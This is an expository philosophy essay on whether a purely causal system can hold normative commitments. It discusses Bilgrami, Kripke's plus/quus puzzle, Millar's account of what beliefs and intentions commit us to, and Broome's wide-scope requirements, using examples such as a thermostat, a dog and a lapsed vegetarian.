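# Whether a causal system can have normative commitments, and what a commitment to reasons requires

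## The question and the terms it needs

A normative commitment is a state that makes certain thoughts or acts count as living up to it or failing it, and that persists through some failures. A driver can be committed to the rules of the road, a scientist to standards of evidence, and a friend to keeping secrets. Philosophers usually explain such a state by a person's relation to reasons, the considerations that count for or against what she does and thinks. Psychologists, biologists and engineers explain what people, animals and machines do by causes, information and behaviour. Philosophers of mind and action ask whether a system that works entirely by cause and effect could have a normative commitment, and how anyone could tell. The question matters for ethics because we praise and blame people partly for how they relate to norms. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative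 Commitments, and Responsible AI*, also raises it for engineers, who design causal systems and do not work directly with reasons.

### Three things that keep to a standard

The first example is a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees. When its sensor reads below 20, a switch closes and the heating comes on. When the sensor reads above 20, the switch opens and the heating goes off. If the sensor starts to read two degrees too high, the room settles at 18 and the thermostat keeps switching as before, so a person has to notice the cold. The 20-degree standard is the householder's. As Fleig-Goldstein remarks of thermostats in general, the right response to a fault is repair, not moral condemnation.

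Suppose a dog has learned to leave the food on the table alone while the family eats, because her owner scolded her when she took some and praised her when she did not. She may still take it once the family leaves the room. *Watched or not* (Mackie, Trehorel and Huber, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which dogs took a forbidden piece of food less often when a person was looking at them than when the person was busy, had turned around or had gone out. The review *Canine perspective-taking* lists several similar findings, some of them with people who only closed their eyes. The effect of closed eyes may be fragile. *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions*, a comparison of dogs in five countries, found no significant difference in the taking of food between owners with open eyes and owners with closed eyes. That result does not undermine the findings about absent people,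 since an owner with closed eyes is still in the room. But even if those findings hold up, they don't show that the dog is only obeying her owner and has no view about the food, because people also behave better when someone is looking.

The remaining case is a woman who has given up meat because she thinks it wrong to kill animals for food. At a wedding, hungry and a little drunk, she eats the lamb. The next morning she thinks she should not have done it, and before the next wedding she asks about the menu. Real cases are less clear-cut. Gfeller (2019), in *"It's Still an Animal that Died for Me"*, interviewed ten adults in Switzerland, most of whom had either stopped eating some animal products altogether or had come to treat eating them as an exception to their normal diet. An exception is not always a breach: someone whose rule is "no meat except at my grandmother's table" does not break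 it by eating meat there. The woman at the wedding had made no such exception, so she broke her own rule, and she knows she did.

All three usually conform to a standard and sometimes fall short of it, but only the woman clearly holds herself to one. She treats the lamb as her failure, so the lapse does not show that she never had the commitment. The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami builds his account of commitment on this readiness for self-criticism. The thermostat has nothing comparable, and people disagree about whether the dog does.

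### Systems, dispositions and norms

A causal system is anything whose behaviour could be described completely in terms of causes and effects, whatever else is true of it. An informational system is a causal system with inner states that steer its behaviour because of the information they carry. The thermostat is an informational system, since the state of its sensor controls the switch because it varies with the temperature of the room. The dog is one too, since she can see and hear where her owner is. If the sciences of the brain are broadly right, the woman is also one.

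A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way when certain conditions hold. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a thermostat has a disposition to switch on below 20 degrees even during a hot summer. Dispositions can also concern other dispositions. Someone who tends to pick up habits from her friends has a disposition to acquire dispositions.

To conform to a norm is to behave as it requires, whatever the cause. A man who has always hated the taste of meat conforms to the woman's own rule better than she does. Yamada (2010) points out in *Rule Following* that any action conforms to infinitely many rules, since it conforms to every rule that requires it under some condition that happens to be true. If the woman orders lentils on a rainy Tuesday, she conforms to the rule that one should order lentils on Tuesdays and to the rule that one should order them in the rain,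 though she has never heard of either.

To follow a norm, one must do what it requires because it requires it. Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher whose *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) influenced much of this debate, warned that if every regularity counted as following a rule, thunder would follow a rule in coming after lightning. He argued that in genuine rule-following, the agent's knowledge or belief that the circumstances are of a certain kind helps bring about the action, rather than the mere fact that they are. The definition of following a norm depends mainly on the word "because," and philosophers disagree about what it means. The dial setting is a cause of the thermostat's switching on, so in a purely causal sense even the thermostat heats the room because the setting requires it. But nobody wants to say that the thermostat therefore follows a norm.

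Following a norm is also different from being committed to it. The woman follows her norm on the evenings when she refuses the lamb for the norm's sake, but she is still committed to it on the evening when she doesn't follow it.

### Reasons

Two senses of "reason" matter throughout this report. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act or attitude. A motivating reason is a consideration in light of which someone acts or believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce childhood obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. If she acts on that consideration, it is also her motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will profit her husband's company, which sells low-sugar drinks. That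 is her motivating reason, but it does not count in favour of her introducing the tax as a minister.

Motivating and normative reasons can differ when someone makes a mistake. A vegetarian who refuses a soup because they falsely believe it contains beef stock acts on a consideration. But on the common view that normative reasons are facts, that consideration is not a normative reason to refuse, because the soup contains no beef stock. The encyclopedia also recognises reasons that explain an act without favouring it or having moved anyone to do it. For example, the wine the woman drank partly explains why she ate the lamb, but having drunk it was not her reason for eating the lamb.

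It can be hard to say which consideration someone acts on, even when she tells us. In *An Important Part of Who I am*, a study of how people on five kinds of diet account for keeping to them, 46.7% of the vegetarians mentioned ethics or morality as something that helped them do so. One of them first cited environmental values, then described feeling "very guilty and disgusted" on eating meat, and concluded that he or she now avoided meat to prevent this discomfort. The motivating reason could be the environment or the discomfort. If it is only the discomfort, this person's case is closer to that of the man who hates the taste. But guilt, unlike the discomfort a dog might feel after being scolded often enough, makes little sense unless the person also thinks that eating meat is wrong.

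### The space of reasons

The best-known image of the contrast between causes and reasons is Sellars's "logical space of reasons". A thermometer reads 20 whenever the room is at 20 degrees. A person might similarly have learned to say "This is green" whenever she looks at something green in good light. For Sellars this reliability is not enough for her words to express knowledge. She must also know that her saying this in such conditions is a reliable sign of something green, so that she could cite this in support of what she says. To call her state knowledge is therefore to credit her with being entitled to her claim and able to defend it. Sellars held that this places the state in the space of reasons, where people justify what they say, rather than describing it empirically. Knowledge still has causes on his account. A person's present ability to give reasons rests on a long history of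 acquiring verbal habits, and nothing in the early part of that history has to count as knowledge.

Sellars's passage was about knowledge. McDowell (2018), in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, extends the image of the space of reasons to beliefs, desires and intentional actions, which we make sense of by showing how they were reasonable given what else the person believed and wanted. He also finds the talk of "empirical description" unfortunate. That someone knows something is a fact, and we often establish it by looking and listening, so it would be odd to deny that stating it describes her. He reads the image as marking a special way of making something intelligible, quite unlike showing that it is an instance of what regularly happens.

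We can describe the woman at the wedding in both ways. We can trace a causal path from a film about slaughterhouses, through lasting changes in her brain, to her refusal of the lamb. We can also say that she refuses it because she thinks the killing wrong, and then it is fair to ask whether she is right and whether her view is consistent with wearing leather shoes. Such questions don't apply to the thermostat. We can ask whether 20 degrees is a sensible temperature for a bedroom, but that is a question for the householder. The dog falls between these two cases. McDowell allows that an animal fleeing from danger responds to something that is in fact a reason to flee, but he denies that it responds to the danger *as* a reason, since it cannot step back and ask whether it should be inclined to flee.

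### The puzzle

With these terms in hand, the difficulty comes down to three claims. Each has a good deal to be said for it.

1. A commitment is a relation to reasons, and no set of dispositions amounts to it, however large the set and whatever brought it about.
2. A causal system has only causes and dispositions.
3. Human beings are causal systems, and they have commitments.

They seem inconsistent. Suppose the woman has a commitment not to eat meat. She is a human being and so a causal system. If a causal system has only causes and dispositions, her commitment must consist in some set of dispositions and their causes. But no such set amounts to a commitment. So she has no commitment, which contradicts our supposition.

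One response is that a commitment is nothing more than a set of dispositions, but a larger set than we have considered so far. The woman tends to refuse meat, and she also tends to feel guilty when she eats it, to accept criticism from others and to plan better for next time. On this view, having enough of these dispositions in the right pattern is all there is to being committed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) surveys a closely related view about meaning, called reductive dispositionalism, which holds that meaning addition by "plus" consists, roughly, in being disposed to answer with the sum. Treating commitments as dispositions allows ordinary science to study them. The standing worry is that facts about dispositions seem to concern what someone would do, while a norm concerns what she ought to do. The woman is disposed to refuse lamb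 on most days and to eat it when drunk at weddings. The reductionist has to explain, without relying on an "ought", why the first disposition reflects her norm and the second is a lapse.

Others reject the word "only" in the claim about causal systems. A causal system, as defined above, is one whose behaviour a causal description could cover completely, which leaves open that other things are true of it. Perhaps a complete causal account of the woman leaves out what she is committed to, just as a complete acoustic record of a speech leaves out whether the speech was any good. People who hold this position mainly need to explain how her commitments are connected to her behaviour.

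Sellars faced this problem too, because he also wrote that in describing and explaining the world "science is the measure of all things". Jim O'Shea discusses the tension in the opening chapter of *Proceedings of the Graduate Philosophy Conference on Normativity*, edited by Achourioti, Andrade and Staudacher (2009). One response is to drop the claim about science, which O'Shea finds attractive in many respects. Another is to keep it but deny that normative activity, as normative, is a proper target for scientific description. O'Shea thinks Sellars wanted something bolder. On this view, a purely naturalistic account could in principle explain the behaviour of people who say "ought", mentioning the word but never using it, yet what those people say with the word could not be said without it. For the causal explanation, Sellars relied on the law of effect, the shaping of behaviour by reward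 and punishment. The dog learned to leave the table alone this way. So if Sellars is right, the difference between the dog and the woman cannot be that the woman's conduct has a higher kind of origin.

In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit (2023) argues that creatures like us could come to follow rules as a by-product of ordinary practices. These begin with becoming sensitized to instances of a kind, as even a simple animal can under conditioning, and go on to include acting jointly with others, and teaching and learning. Such an account shows how rule-following might have arisen among causal systems, but it is open to dispute whether it also shows what rule-following is.

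One can deny either half of the claim that human beings are causal systems with commitments. The first option is to deny that people are entirely causal systems. Sellars read Kant in roughly this spirit, describing Kant's practical reason as "an intruder in the natural order". This view requires an exception to the causal order whenever somebody acts on principle. The second option is to deny that people have commitments, if having one is supposed to be a fact about them. Here too the debate about meaning provides a model. In Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, a sceptic looks for a fact that makes it true that a speaker means one thing rather than another, finds none, and concludes that there is no such fact. Kripke then develops a "sceptical solution", which tries to preserve our ordinary talk of meaning without such facts. A sceptic about commitments could likewise keep calling the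 woman a committed vegetarian, and even find this way of talking indispensable, while denying that it states a fact about her.

### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments in this area often go wrong by confusing three questions: what a commitment is, what sorts of thing can have one, and how anyone could know that a particular thing has one. Someone could be sure that people have commitments and dogs do not, without knowing how to define a commitment. A machine or an animal could also have a commitment that no available evidence would reveal.

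Fleig-Goldstein relies on this separation. He proposes a behavioural test of how well a system copes when its own limits change, and claims that passing it is necessary and sufficient for having a commitment. He does not offer the test as an analysis of what a commitment is, and he stays neutral on whether commitments are identical with the capacity it identifies. He compares it to a memory test. If someone recalls forty words from a list, we know she has at least that much memory, even if we haven't found where in her brain the words are stored.

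The comparison is of limited help because everyone already agrees that recalling words is a way of remembering them, but people do not agree on which behaviour shows a commitment. We can trust a proposed test only if it gives the right verdict in clear cases. The thermostat should fail it, and the woman should pass it, including on the morning after the wedding. We could then learn something we did not already believe by applying the test to the dog.

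## Why a commitment is more than a disposition

The woman at the wedding ate the lamb but remained committed to not eating meat. In *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, a summary of his 2006 book, Bilgrami (2010) argues from cases like hers that a commitment cannot be a disposition.

### The argument from failure

1. Someone who has a disposition does what it disposes her to do when conditions are suitable. If she repeatedly fails to do it under those conditions, we should doubt that she has the disposition.
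2. Someone who has a commitment can repeatedly fail to do what it requires, even under suitable conditions, without giving us reason to doubt that she has it, so long as she tries to do better.
3. So a commitment is not a disposition to do what it requires.

Suppose a man says he tends to get up at six, but for a month he gets up at nine every day, though nothing keeps him up late or stops him from rising earlier. He doesn't have that tendency. If he had instead resolved to get up at six, he could still be committed to it after the same month. He could show this by moving the alarm clock across the room, apologising to the friend who waits to go running with him, and not arguing when she calls him lazy.

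The second premise rests on a claim about norms. Bilgrami (2017) states it more strongly in *Norm and Failure in Mind and Meaning*, where he says that something is not a norm if nobody could fail to live up to it. He does not count "engine failure" or "heart failure" as failures of this kind. An engine that fails has only stopped doing what engines of its kind tend to do. We may criticise the owner for neglecting it, but only because we value what engines make possible.

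The argument from failure shows that we think of commitments and dispositions differently, but it does not show that they could never turn out to be the same state. Evidence can count against one description of a thing and not against another. For example, the police may have evidence against the butler and none against the man in the photograph, even though that man is the butler. Bilgrami argues separately, as part of his case against naturalism, that commitments and dispositions are not the same state.

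### Readiness to do better

If a month of late mornings doesn't count against the man's commitment to rise earlier, something else must distinguish him from a neighbour who also gets up at nine but has no such commitment. Bilgrami's answer is that the man is prepared to accept criticism for his failures and to try to do better, perhaps by cultivating the dispositions he would need. The 2017 paper adds guilt and self-criticism. The man need not have noticed his failures yet, as long as he would respond in these ways if he did.

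Because the readiness is conditional, a person can have a commitment and still behave in ways that conflict with it. Bilgrami describes someone who says that her health is fine while her friends can see that she is anxious about it. He thinks she has two conflicting states, a commitment to her being healthy and an anxious disposition that she doesn't recognise, although the simplest view is that she is wrong about what she believes. He adds that if she sincerely says she believes she is healthy, she must have the commitment, because only the same readiness to accept criticism and do better could establish her sincerity. This seems too quick, because a person could honestly announce that she is committed to getting up at six and then discover, when criticised, that she does not care. Bilgrami has to call her announcement insincere, when it would be more natural to call it a mistake.

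Bilgrami applies the same division to desires. A "desire to smoke" can be an urge, as in someone trying to quit, or a commitment, as in someone who thinks she ought to smoke. An actor who dislikes cigarettes but thinks he should learn to smoke for a part has the commitment without the urge. Bilgrami holds that someone with both has two states, and that the word "desire" is ambiguous between them.

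Thomas Baldwin, one of two critics in the 2010 symposium on Bilgrami's book, doubts that desires as such are commitments. Thinking "I believe it's raining, but it isn't" is incoherent because the belief commits one to its being so, whereas thinking "I want another cigarette, but I'm not going to have one" is coherent. Baldwin concludes that only the desires we endorse involve commitments. Bilgrami replied that his book had already said this, and the two seem to mostly agree on this point.

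### Knowing one's own commitments

Bilgrami also holds that people must know what they are committed to. Having a commitment involves trying to live up to it after a failure, and people cannot try to live up to a commitment they do not know they have. An urge, however, can go unnoticed for years.

Calvin Normore, the other critic in the symposium, thinks that he has commitments to his family that he never undertook, and others that he undertook but does not acknowledge. He also thinks that some commitments follow logically from others in ways he doesn't fully understand. Bilgrami answers by distinguishing a person's commitments from the things they commit her to, which become her own commitments only when she acknowledges them. He admits that this use of "commitment" is narrower than usual. Alan Millar, for instance, speaks of the commitments that a belief or an intention brings with it.

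The argument has a gap even when "commitment" has this narrower sense. To try to live up to a commitment, I must know about it when I try, but it doesn't follow that I knew about it before. Imagine a man who has never thought about the privacy of other people's letters. One day he is reading his daughter's, and he stops, ashamed. Bilgrami's two conditions give different answers about when his commitment began. If readiness to respond in this way is enough, he had it all along, but if he also had to know about it, it began with the shame.

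Bilgrami's second argument extends the requirement of self-knowledge to the urges behind any act that we can justifiably resent. It starts from P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which describes "reactive attitudes" such as resentment, indignation and gratitude. We have these attitudes towards people whose good or ill will matters to us. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt gives me reason to resent him. Strawson contrasted these attitudes with an "objective" one, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train, and which is the only attitude that a faulty thermostat calls for.

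As Bilgrami reads him, Strawson held that we can't tell which causes are coercive without drawing on what we blame people for and what we excuse. On this reading, he denied that we can first find out whether an act had the right kind of cause and only then blame the agent for it, as many philosophers had thought we must. Bilgrami adds that we are justified in resenting an act only if the agent knew of the state of mind behind it. Krista Lawlor objected in a review of his book that when a self-deceived person hurts someone out of spite, we also hold the spite against her. Bilgrami grants that we do, but he thinks we are not justified. His answer is hard to accept, since many people would count her failure to notice her own spite as a further fault.

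Reactive attitudes such as resentment do not by themselves separate commitments from dispositions. Bilgrami thinks we can justifiably resent what someone does on an urge, provided she knows about the urge. But these attitudes do help explain what it means to accept criticism, as his condition requires. Accepting criticism involves more than putting up with it. The man who sleeps until nine, for example, accepts that his friend is right to be annoyed.

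### Commitment and performance

Bilgrami credits Isaac Levi, an American philosopher who wrote about how people should revise their beliefs, with the first detailed account of commitment in the study of the mind. Levi distinguished commitment from performance, which is what people actually think, say and are disposed to say. In his view, anyone who fully believes something is committed to believing whatever follows from it by logic. For example, anyone who accepts the usual axioms of arithmetic is committed to the claim that 1,234,567 is divisible by 127, though hardly anyone is disposed to say so when asked. Performance always falls short of commitment because a belief has infinitely many consequences.

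Levi thought that people can have commitments they are unable to fulfil completely. He thought they should fulfil them as far as they can and look for ways to extend their abilities, for example by studying logic, using a calculator, or seeing a therapist if anxiety impairs their judgement. Someone who does the long division and finds no remainder has improved her performance without changing her commitments. Her commitments would change if she came to doubt one of the axioms.

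Bilgrami points out that someone who believes there is a table in front of her ought to believe there is something in front of her, even if the thought never occurs to her. So we can distinguish commitments from dispositions without relying on the claim that finite creatures have infinite commitments, which might seem absurd.

Bilgrami also uses lapses of attention to argue that each belief is a commitment in its own right. Suppose a man believes that his sister is in Rome. While he is reading the newspaper, someone asks whether she is at home in Leeds, and he says "yes". Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of mind and language, held that beliefs are dispositions that answer to general principles of rationality, such as consistency. According to Bilgrami, consistency requires at most that the man give up either the belief or the "yes". But he should obviously take back the "yes". Bilgrami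 explains this by saying that the belief was a commitment and the absent-minded answer was not. A follower of Davidson could reply that the man also has beliefs about his sister's flight and her postcards, and that to be consistent with all of these he must keep the belief that she is in Rome. So the example fits Bilgrami's view well but doesn't rule out Davidson's.

### Plus and quus

The best-known case against identifying a normative state with a disposition is about meaning. It comes from the sceptic in Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never before added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. The sceptic suggests that in the past you used "+" for a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

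- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have done so far fits both plus and quus. If you meant quus, you should now answer 5 to be consistent with what you meant before. The sceptic asks what fact about you shows that you meant plus.

A natural answer is that even before anyone asked, you were disposed to say 125. Kripke gives three reasons for rejecting it, some stronger than others.

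**Finitude.** Addition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, but some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to give their sum. Your dispositions therefore fit both addition and a function that differs from it only for numbers that long. A defender of dispositions might object that you would give the right answers if you had a larger brain and a longer life. Kripke replies that nobody knows what you would do then, and that you might go mad. Stipulating that the larger brain lets you carry out your intention to add assumes that you intend to add, which is the point in question. Jerry Fodor responds that scientists often rely on idealisations, such as the ideal gas law, without knowing everything that would happen if they came true. This weakens the finitude argument, but it doesn't show which idealisation is the right one for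 a person who is adding.

Some people regularly forget to carry. Asked for 68 + 57, such a person adds 8 and 7, writes down 5, forgets the 1, and answers 115. If he means by "+" whatever function he is disposed to compute, then 115 is the right answer and he has made no mistake. To allow for mistakes, the dispositionalist must count only the dispositions that reveal what the person means. Boghossian, in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, thinks that any dispositional theory has to do this by appealing to ideal conditions, under which a person's cognitive mechanisms cannot go wrong. It is hard to describe those conditions without saying that they are the ones in which he gives the sum.

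**Normativity.** Kripke's last point would hold even for someone who never made a mistake. If you meant addition, it follows that you should answer 125, not that you will. In Kripke's words, the relation of meaning and intention to future action is "normative, not descriptive".

Boghossian doubts that this point shows as much as Kripke hoped. If I mean addition by "+", it is correct for me to say "125". But if I want to mislead you, perhaps I ought to say something else. Meaning gives me a standard of correctness, but I need a further aim, such as telling the truth, before I ought to meet it. He adds that if a dispositionalist could describe the ideal conditions, the gap between what someone would say under them and what she actually says might capture this standard. He finds it harder to explain how my grasp of a word's meaning justifies my use of it. My being disposed to say "green" does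 not justify my saying it. Neither does the fact that I would say it under ideal conditions, since I don't usually know what those conditions are. Boghossian thinks this is a problem for every account of meaning, not only dispositional ones.

Bilgrami adopts Kripke's argument for beliefs, desires and intentions, but does not defend it for the meanings of words. In the 2017 paper he denies that meaning is normative in the way intention is. If I say "I am going towndown", I have failed to make the sound I intended, but I still mean that I am going downtown, and my listener will probably understand me. Bilgrami cannot find anything that would count as failing to mean what I intend to mean, and without the possibility of failure he sees no norm. Intentions to act do allow for failure. If I intend to take an umbrella to work and leave without it, I have failed by the standard my intention set.

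### Masked dispositions

A wine glass packed in foam does not break when someone drops it, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say that the foam masks the glass's disposition to break. The glass could survive a hundred drops in its foam without giving us any reason to doubt that it is fragile, so dispositions, like commitments, can outlast failures.

The first premise of the argument from failure allows for this, because it concerns only failures under suitable conditions, and foam is not a suitable condition for breaking. But the second premise then requires that people sometimes fail when nothing interferes. The woman at the wedding is not an example of this, since she was hungry and had been drinking. We may find a similar interference behind every lapse if we look hard enough.

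Wedgwood (2007), in *Normativism defended*, bases a theory of rationality on this thought. He agrees with Bilgrami that norms are essential to the mind, but he gives dispositions a central place. He holds that possessing a concept requires a disposition to conform to basic rational requirements, such as a disposition to accept certain fundamental inferences. People who reason badly still have the disposition, but interference or abnormal conditions prevent it from showing. Rey (2007) rejects the view that Wedgwood and Bilgrami share. He argues that rational norms are not part of what gives a thought its content, and he separates a person's competence with a concept from how rationally she performs with it. Levi would also call the latter performance, but competence in Rey's sense is something for psychologists to discover and implies nothing about what the person ought to think.

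Bilgrami's 2017 paper contains two possible replies to the point about masking. One is that a person can desire to help the poor, in the sense of being committed to it, without even a weak disposition to help them, in which case there would be nothing to mask. But suppose a man never gives anything, feels guilty whenever he walks past a beggar, and accepts that he is mean. Bilgrami would say that he has the commitment and no disposition to give. Wedgwood could say that he has the disposition and that his meanness masks it. It is hard to see how his behaviour could show which of them is right.

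The other reply is that we can't say when conditions are "suitable" for a person without using a norm. Physicists can say in advance what sorts of thing would disturb a falling body, but nobody can say in advance what sorts of thing might keep a thirsty person from drinking the water she believes she should drink. She might prefer orange juice, feel lazy, or get distracted. Bilgrami sees nothing that these cases have in common except that she doesn't do what it would be rational to do. But even if he is right, an open-ended list of obstacles is not enough to bring in a norm. We can't list everything that might stop an acorn from becoming an oak either, and we don't conclude that acorns have commitments.

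The masking objection does weaken Bilgrami's argument, because surviving failures doesn't show that a state is a commitment. But the objection doesn't address a more important difference, which is how the woman responds to her failure. The foam-packed glass makes no mistake by staying whole, and it does nothing to get out of its packing. Bilgrami makes a similar point about litmus paper. If blue litmus stopped turning red in acid, chemists would begin to doubt their generalisation or revise their theory. When the woman eats the lamb, nobody has to revise their view of what she is committed to, and she herself starts to bring her conduct back into line.

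### Is readiness one more disposition?

The distinction between commitments and dispositions now depends mostly on Bilgrami's positive condition, readiness to accept criticism. But such readiness seems to be just a disposition to accept it. So a commitment may be a disposition after all, though a higher-order one, about other dispositions and how they fail.

A higher-order disposition is not necessarily a commitment, however. Someone who has never smoked may have no disposition to smoke but be disposed to acquire one, because she is prone to addiction. She is not committed to smoking. If she does become addicted, her craving leads her to buy more cigarettes after a day without them. Her habit now resumes after interruptions, much as the early riser's commitment is supposed to do. But she does not regard the day without cigarettes as a failure, and if she is trying to quit, she regards it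 as a success. We could add further levels, such as a tendency to spend time with people who make her more prone to addiction, and still have no commitment.

Bilgrami grants that having a commitment may involve second-order dispositions, but denies that this reduces commitments to dispositions. The second-order dispositions are to criticise oneself for failing to live up to the commitment and to try to live up to it in future. In his 2017 paper, he argues that we can't describe them without mentioning the commitment, so they don't explain the commitment in other terms. The addict lacks a commitment because we can describe her craving completely without saying that she falls short of anything.

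A reductionist will answer that we can describe the early riser in the same neutral way. He moves the clock, says certain words to his friend, and has an unpleasant feeling when he looks at the time. Bilgrami would say that this description omits that the words are an apology and the feeling is guilt. He is probably right that we can't *define* a commitment in such terms, but the argument from failure left open whether a commitment could still *be* a pattern of such events.

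Bilgrami accepts that readiness is a disposition, so his own first premise applies to it. If the man sleeps until nine for a year and never minds, although he has noticed and nothing is dulling his feelings, we should doubt that he is ready to criticise himself, and so doubt that he is committed to getting up at six. Behaviour can therefore count against a commitment, but it must be his behaviour after a failure, not the failure itself. Bilgrami does better to accept this result than to avoid it by treating the readiness as a further commitment to criticise oneself when one fails, because that commitment would need a readiness of its own, and so on without end. We can then use his condition to decide whom to count as committed, provided that we already understand what it is to see something as a failure and a criticism as deserved.

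## How a commitment relates to reasons and obligations

When we say that someone has failed to live up to a commitment, we imply that she ought to have done something and didn't, but we don't specify what she ought to have done or why. The British philosopher Alan Millar gives an unusually exact answer for two common states, believing something and intending to do something. He uses the word "commitment" for something that a belief *incurs*, whereas Bilgrami uses it for the belief itself.

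### What beliefs and intentions commit us to

Millar, who summarises his 2004 book in *Symposium on Understanding People* (Pedrini, Millar and colleagues, 2007), sees two problems with the idea that people ought to believe whatever follows from their beliefs. The first is that some beliefs are crazy. If a man believes that all doctors are murderers, and his sister is a doctor, he should change his mind about doctors rather than conclude that his sister is a murderer. The second is that beliefs have infinitely many consequences, and nobody could believe them all.

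Millar avoids both problems by applying the "ought" to a combination of attitudes. He counts three possible verdicts on a claim: believing it, disbelieving it and suspending judgement. His two principles then come to this:

- If p implies q, believing p commits you to believing q. That is, you ought to avoid believing p while giving any verdict on q other than belief.
- Intending to do something commits you to doing whatever is necessary for it. That is, you ought to avoid keeping the intention while never getting round to what is necessary.

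Pianalto, in a review of *Understanding People*, illustrates both with stolen cookies. Suppose I believe that either Jim or Mary took my cookies, and that Mary didn't. I am then committed to believing that Jim did. I can discharge this commitment by believing it or by giving up one of the first two beliefs, perhaps because Mary has crumbs on her sleeve. If I then intend to refill the jar, and can do so only by going to the shop, I am committed to going. I can discharge this commitment by going or by deciding not to refill the jar.

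The man with the strange view of doctors can likewise discharge his commitment by giving up the view. The principle also doesn't require anyone to believe infinitely many things, because it only restricts which verdict a person gives if she gives one. But it may still be too strict. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that it can be reasonable to withhold belief from a consequence that is far from obvious. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic but hasn't done the division seems right to suspend judgement on whether 1,234,567 is divisible by 127. Suspending judgement is a verdict, though, so by Millar's principle she is doing something she ought to avoid. Millar can reply that failing to meet a commitment through ignorance need not be irrational, since he doesn't count every error as a failure of rationality.

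Millar says that the basic commitment of an intention is to do what is *in fact* necessary to carry it out, whatever the person believes. Suppose a woman intends to visit her aunt in hospital but is mistaken about which hospital her aunt is in. Her intention commits her to going to the right one. Together with her mistaken belief, it also gives her a derivative commitment to going to the wrong one. Millar allows that the two commitments can conflict, but he thinks the derivative one exists for the sake of the basic one, which explains why she would change direction as soon as somebody corrected her.

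People can discharge these commitments by giving up the state that incurs them, which may make the commitments look too easy to escape. The woman at the wedding could have escaped the commitment that came with her intention to avoid meat by dropping that intention just before the lamb arrived. But she would still have been committed by her belief that it is wrong to kill animals for food, and she can't stop believing that just because she is hungry. In fact she gave up neither the belief nor the intention.

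### Rules, roles and promises

Millar extends his definition to what he calls practices, which are activities partly defined by rules. Football is a practice because someone who was not subject to its rules would not be playing football. Walking across a park is not, because even if the park has rules, the walker would be doing the same thing without them. Millar concludes only that footballers ought to follow the rules or stop playing, so a player can comply by leaving the pitch.

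This lets Millar agree with the English moral philosopher Philippa Foot that the existence of rules of etiquette doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to follow them. Some of those rules are silly, and a few are objectionable. People who take part in the practice are committed to following its rules, but perhaps they ought to stop taking part. Millar says the same of offices such as army officer or chief executive, whose holders can carry out their duties or resign.

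Practices don't need written rules. Millar describes people sharing a flat who have never discussed what counts as an undertaking. While they are dividing up the chores, one of them says he will buy the food. The others now rely on him, and if he comes back with nothing and no excuse, they will think some criticism is justified.

But promises are harder to escape than intentions. The flatmate can't end his commitment by announcing that he no longer takes part in the practice of making promises. He must buy the food or get the others to release him. If he had only intended to buy it, and told nobody, he could have changed his mind.

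Despite this difference, Millar models intentions on promises. Incurring a commitment to do something is part of what it is to promise to do it, and a person who didn't accept this would not have grasped the concept. Millar thinks the connection between an intention and the means of carrying it out works in the same way. He observes that I can take a detached interest in my own irritability, watching to see what it makes me do next, perhaps with a short story in mind, but I can't take the same attitude to an intention. If I think "I intend to go to Peru" and regard it as an open question whether this requires anything of me, it is hard to see how I still intend to go. Paul Noordhof, one of the critics in the symposium, replies that such detachment is often possible, and that where it isn't, this is because we endorse the attitude. Someone who knows she intends to finish a thesis she has stopped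 believing in may be a case of the detachment he has in mind.

### The poisoner

Suppose a nephew has no good reason to kill his uncle but decides to poison him, and can do so only by buying arsenic. If intending an end gives a person a reason to take the means, the nephew's decision has created a reason for him to buy arsenic. Michael Bratman, an American philosopher of action, called this "bootstrapping" in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), after the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

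John Broome, a British philosopher and economist, showed how to keep the link between ends and means without this result. Assume that the nephew knows that he must buy the arsenic. We can state the requirement on him in two ways, depending on how much of the sentence the "ought" covers:

- Narrow: if you intend the end, you ought to intend the means.
- Wide: you ought to (intend the means if you intend the end).

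E stands for intending the end, M for intending the means, and O for "you ought to see to it that". The narrow form is E → O(M), and the wide form is O(E → M). The nephew has three main options.

| What the nephew does | Narrow form | Wide form |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the plan and intends to buy arsenic | He does what he ought | He complies |
| Keeps the plan but does not intend to buy arsenic | He fails to do what he ought | He fails to comply |
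| Gives up the plan | The "ought" no longer applies to him | He complies |

The same combination violates both forms, but while he still has the plan, only the narrow form implies that he ought to intend to buy arsenic, which is absurd. The wide form avoids this because he can also comply with it by giving up the plan. Similarly, a guest who has just poured himself a whisky can comply with a rule against drinking and driving by not drinking it or by not driving.

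However, the nephew can comply with the wide form just as well by buying the arsenic as by giving up the plan. He violates it if he keeps the plan but never buys the arsenic, even though his uncle is safer as a result. Buying the arsenic is wrong because murder is wrong, and the wide form does not include that.

Critics of the wide form object that it treats different ways of complying as equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, a third way to comply is to stop believing that the means are necessary. For example, a student might intend to pass an exam and know that she won't pass without studying, yet not intend to study. She could become coherent by persuading herself that she will pass anyway, but this seems worse than studying or giving up on the exam. A defender of the wide form can say that it only identifies which combinations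 of attitudes to avoid, and that her wishful thinking violates a separate requirement to believe what the evidence supports.

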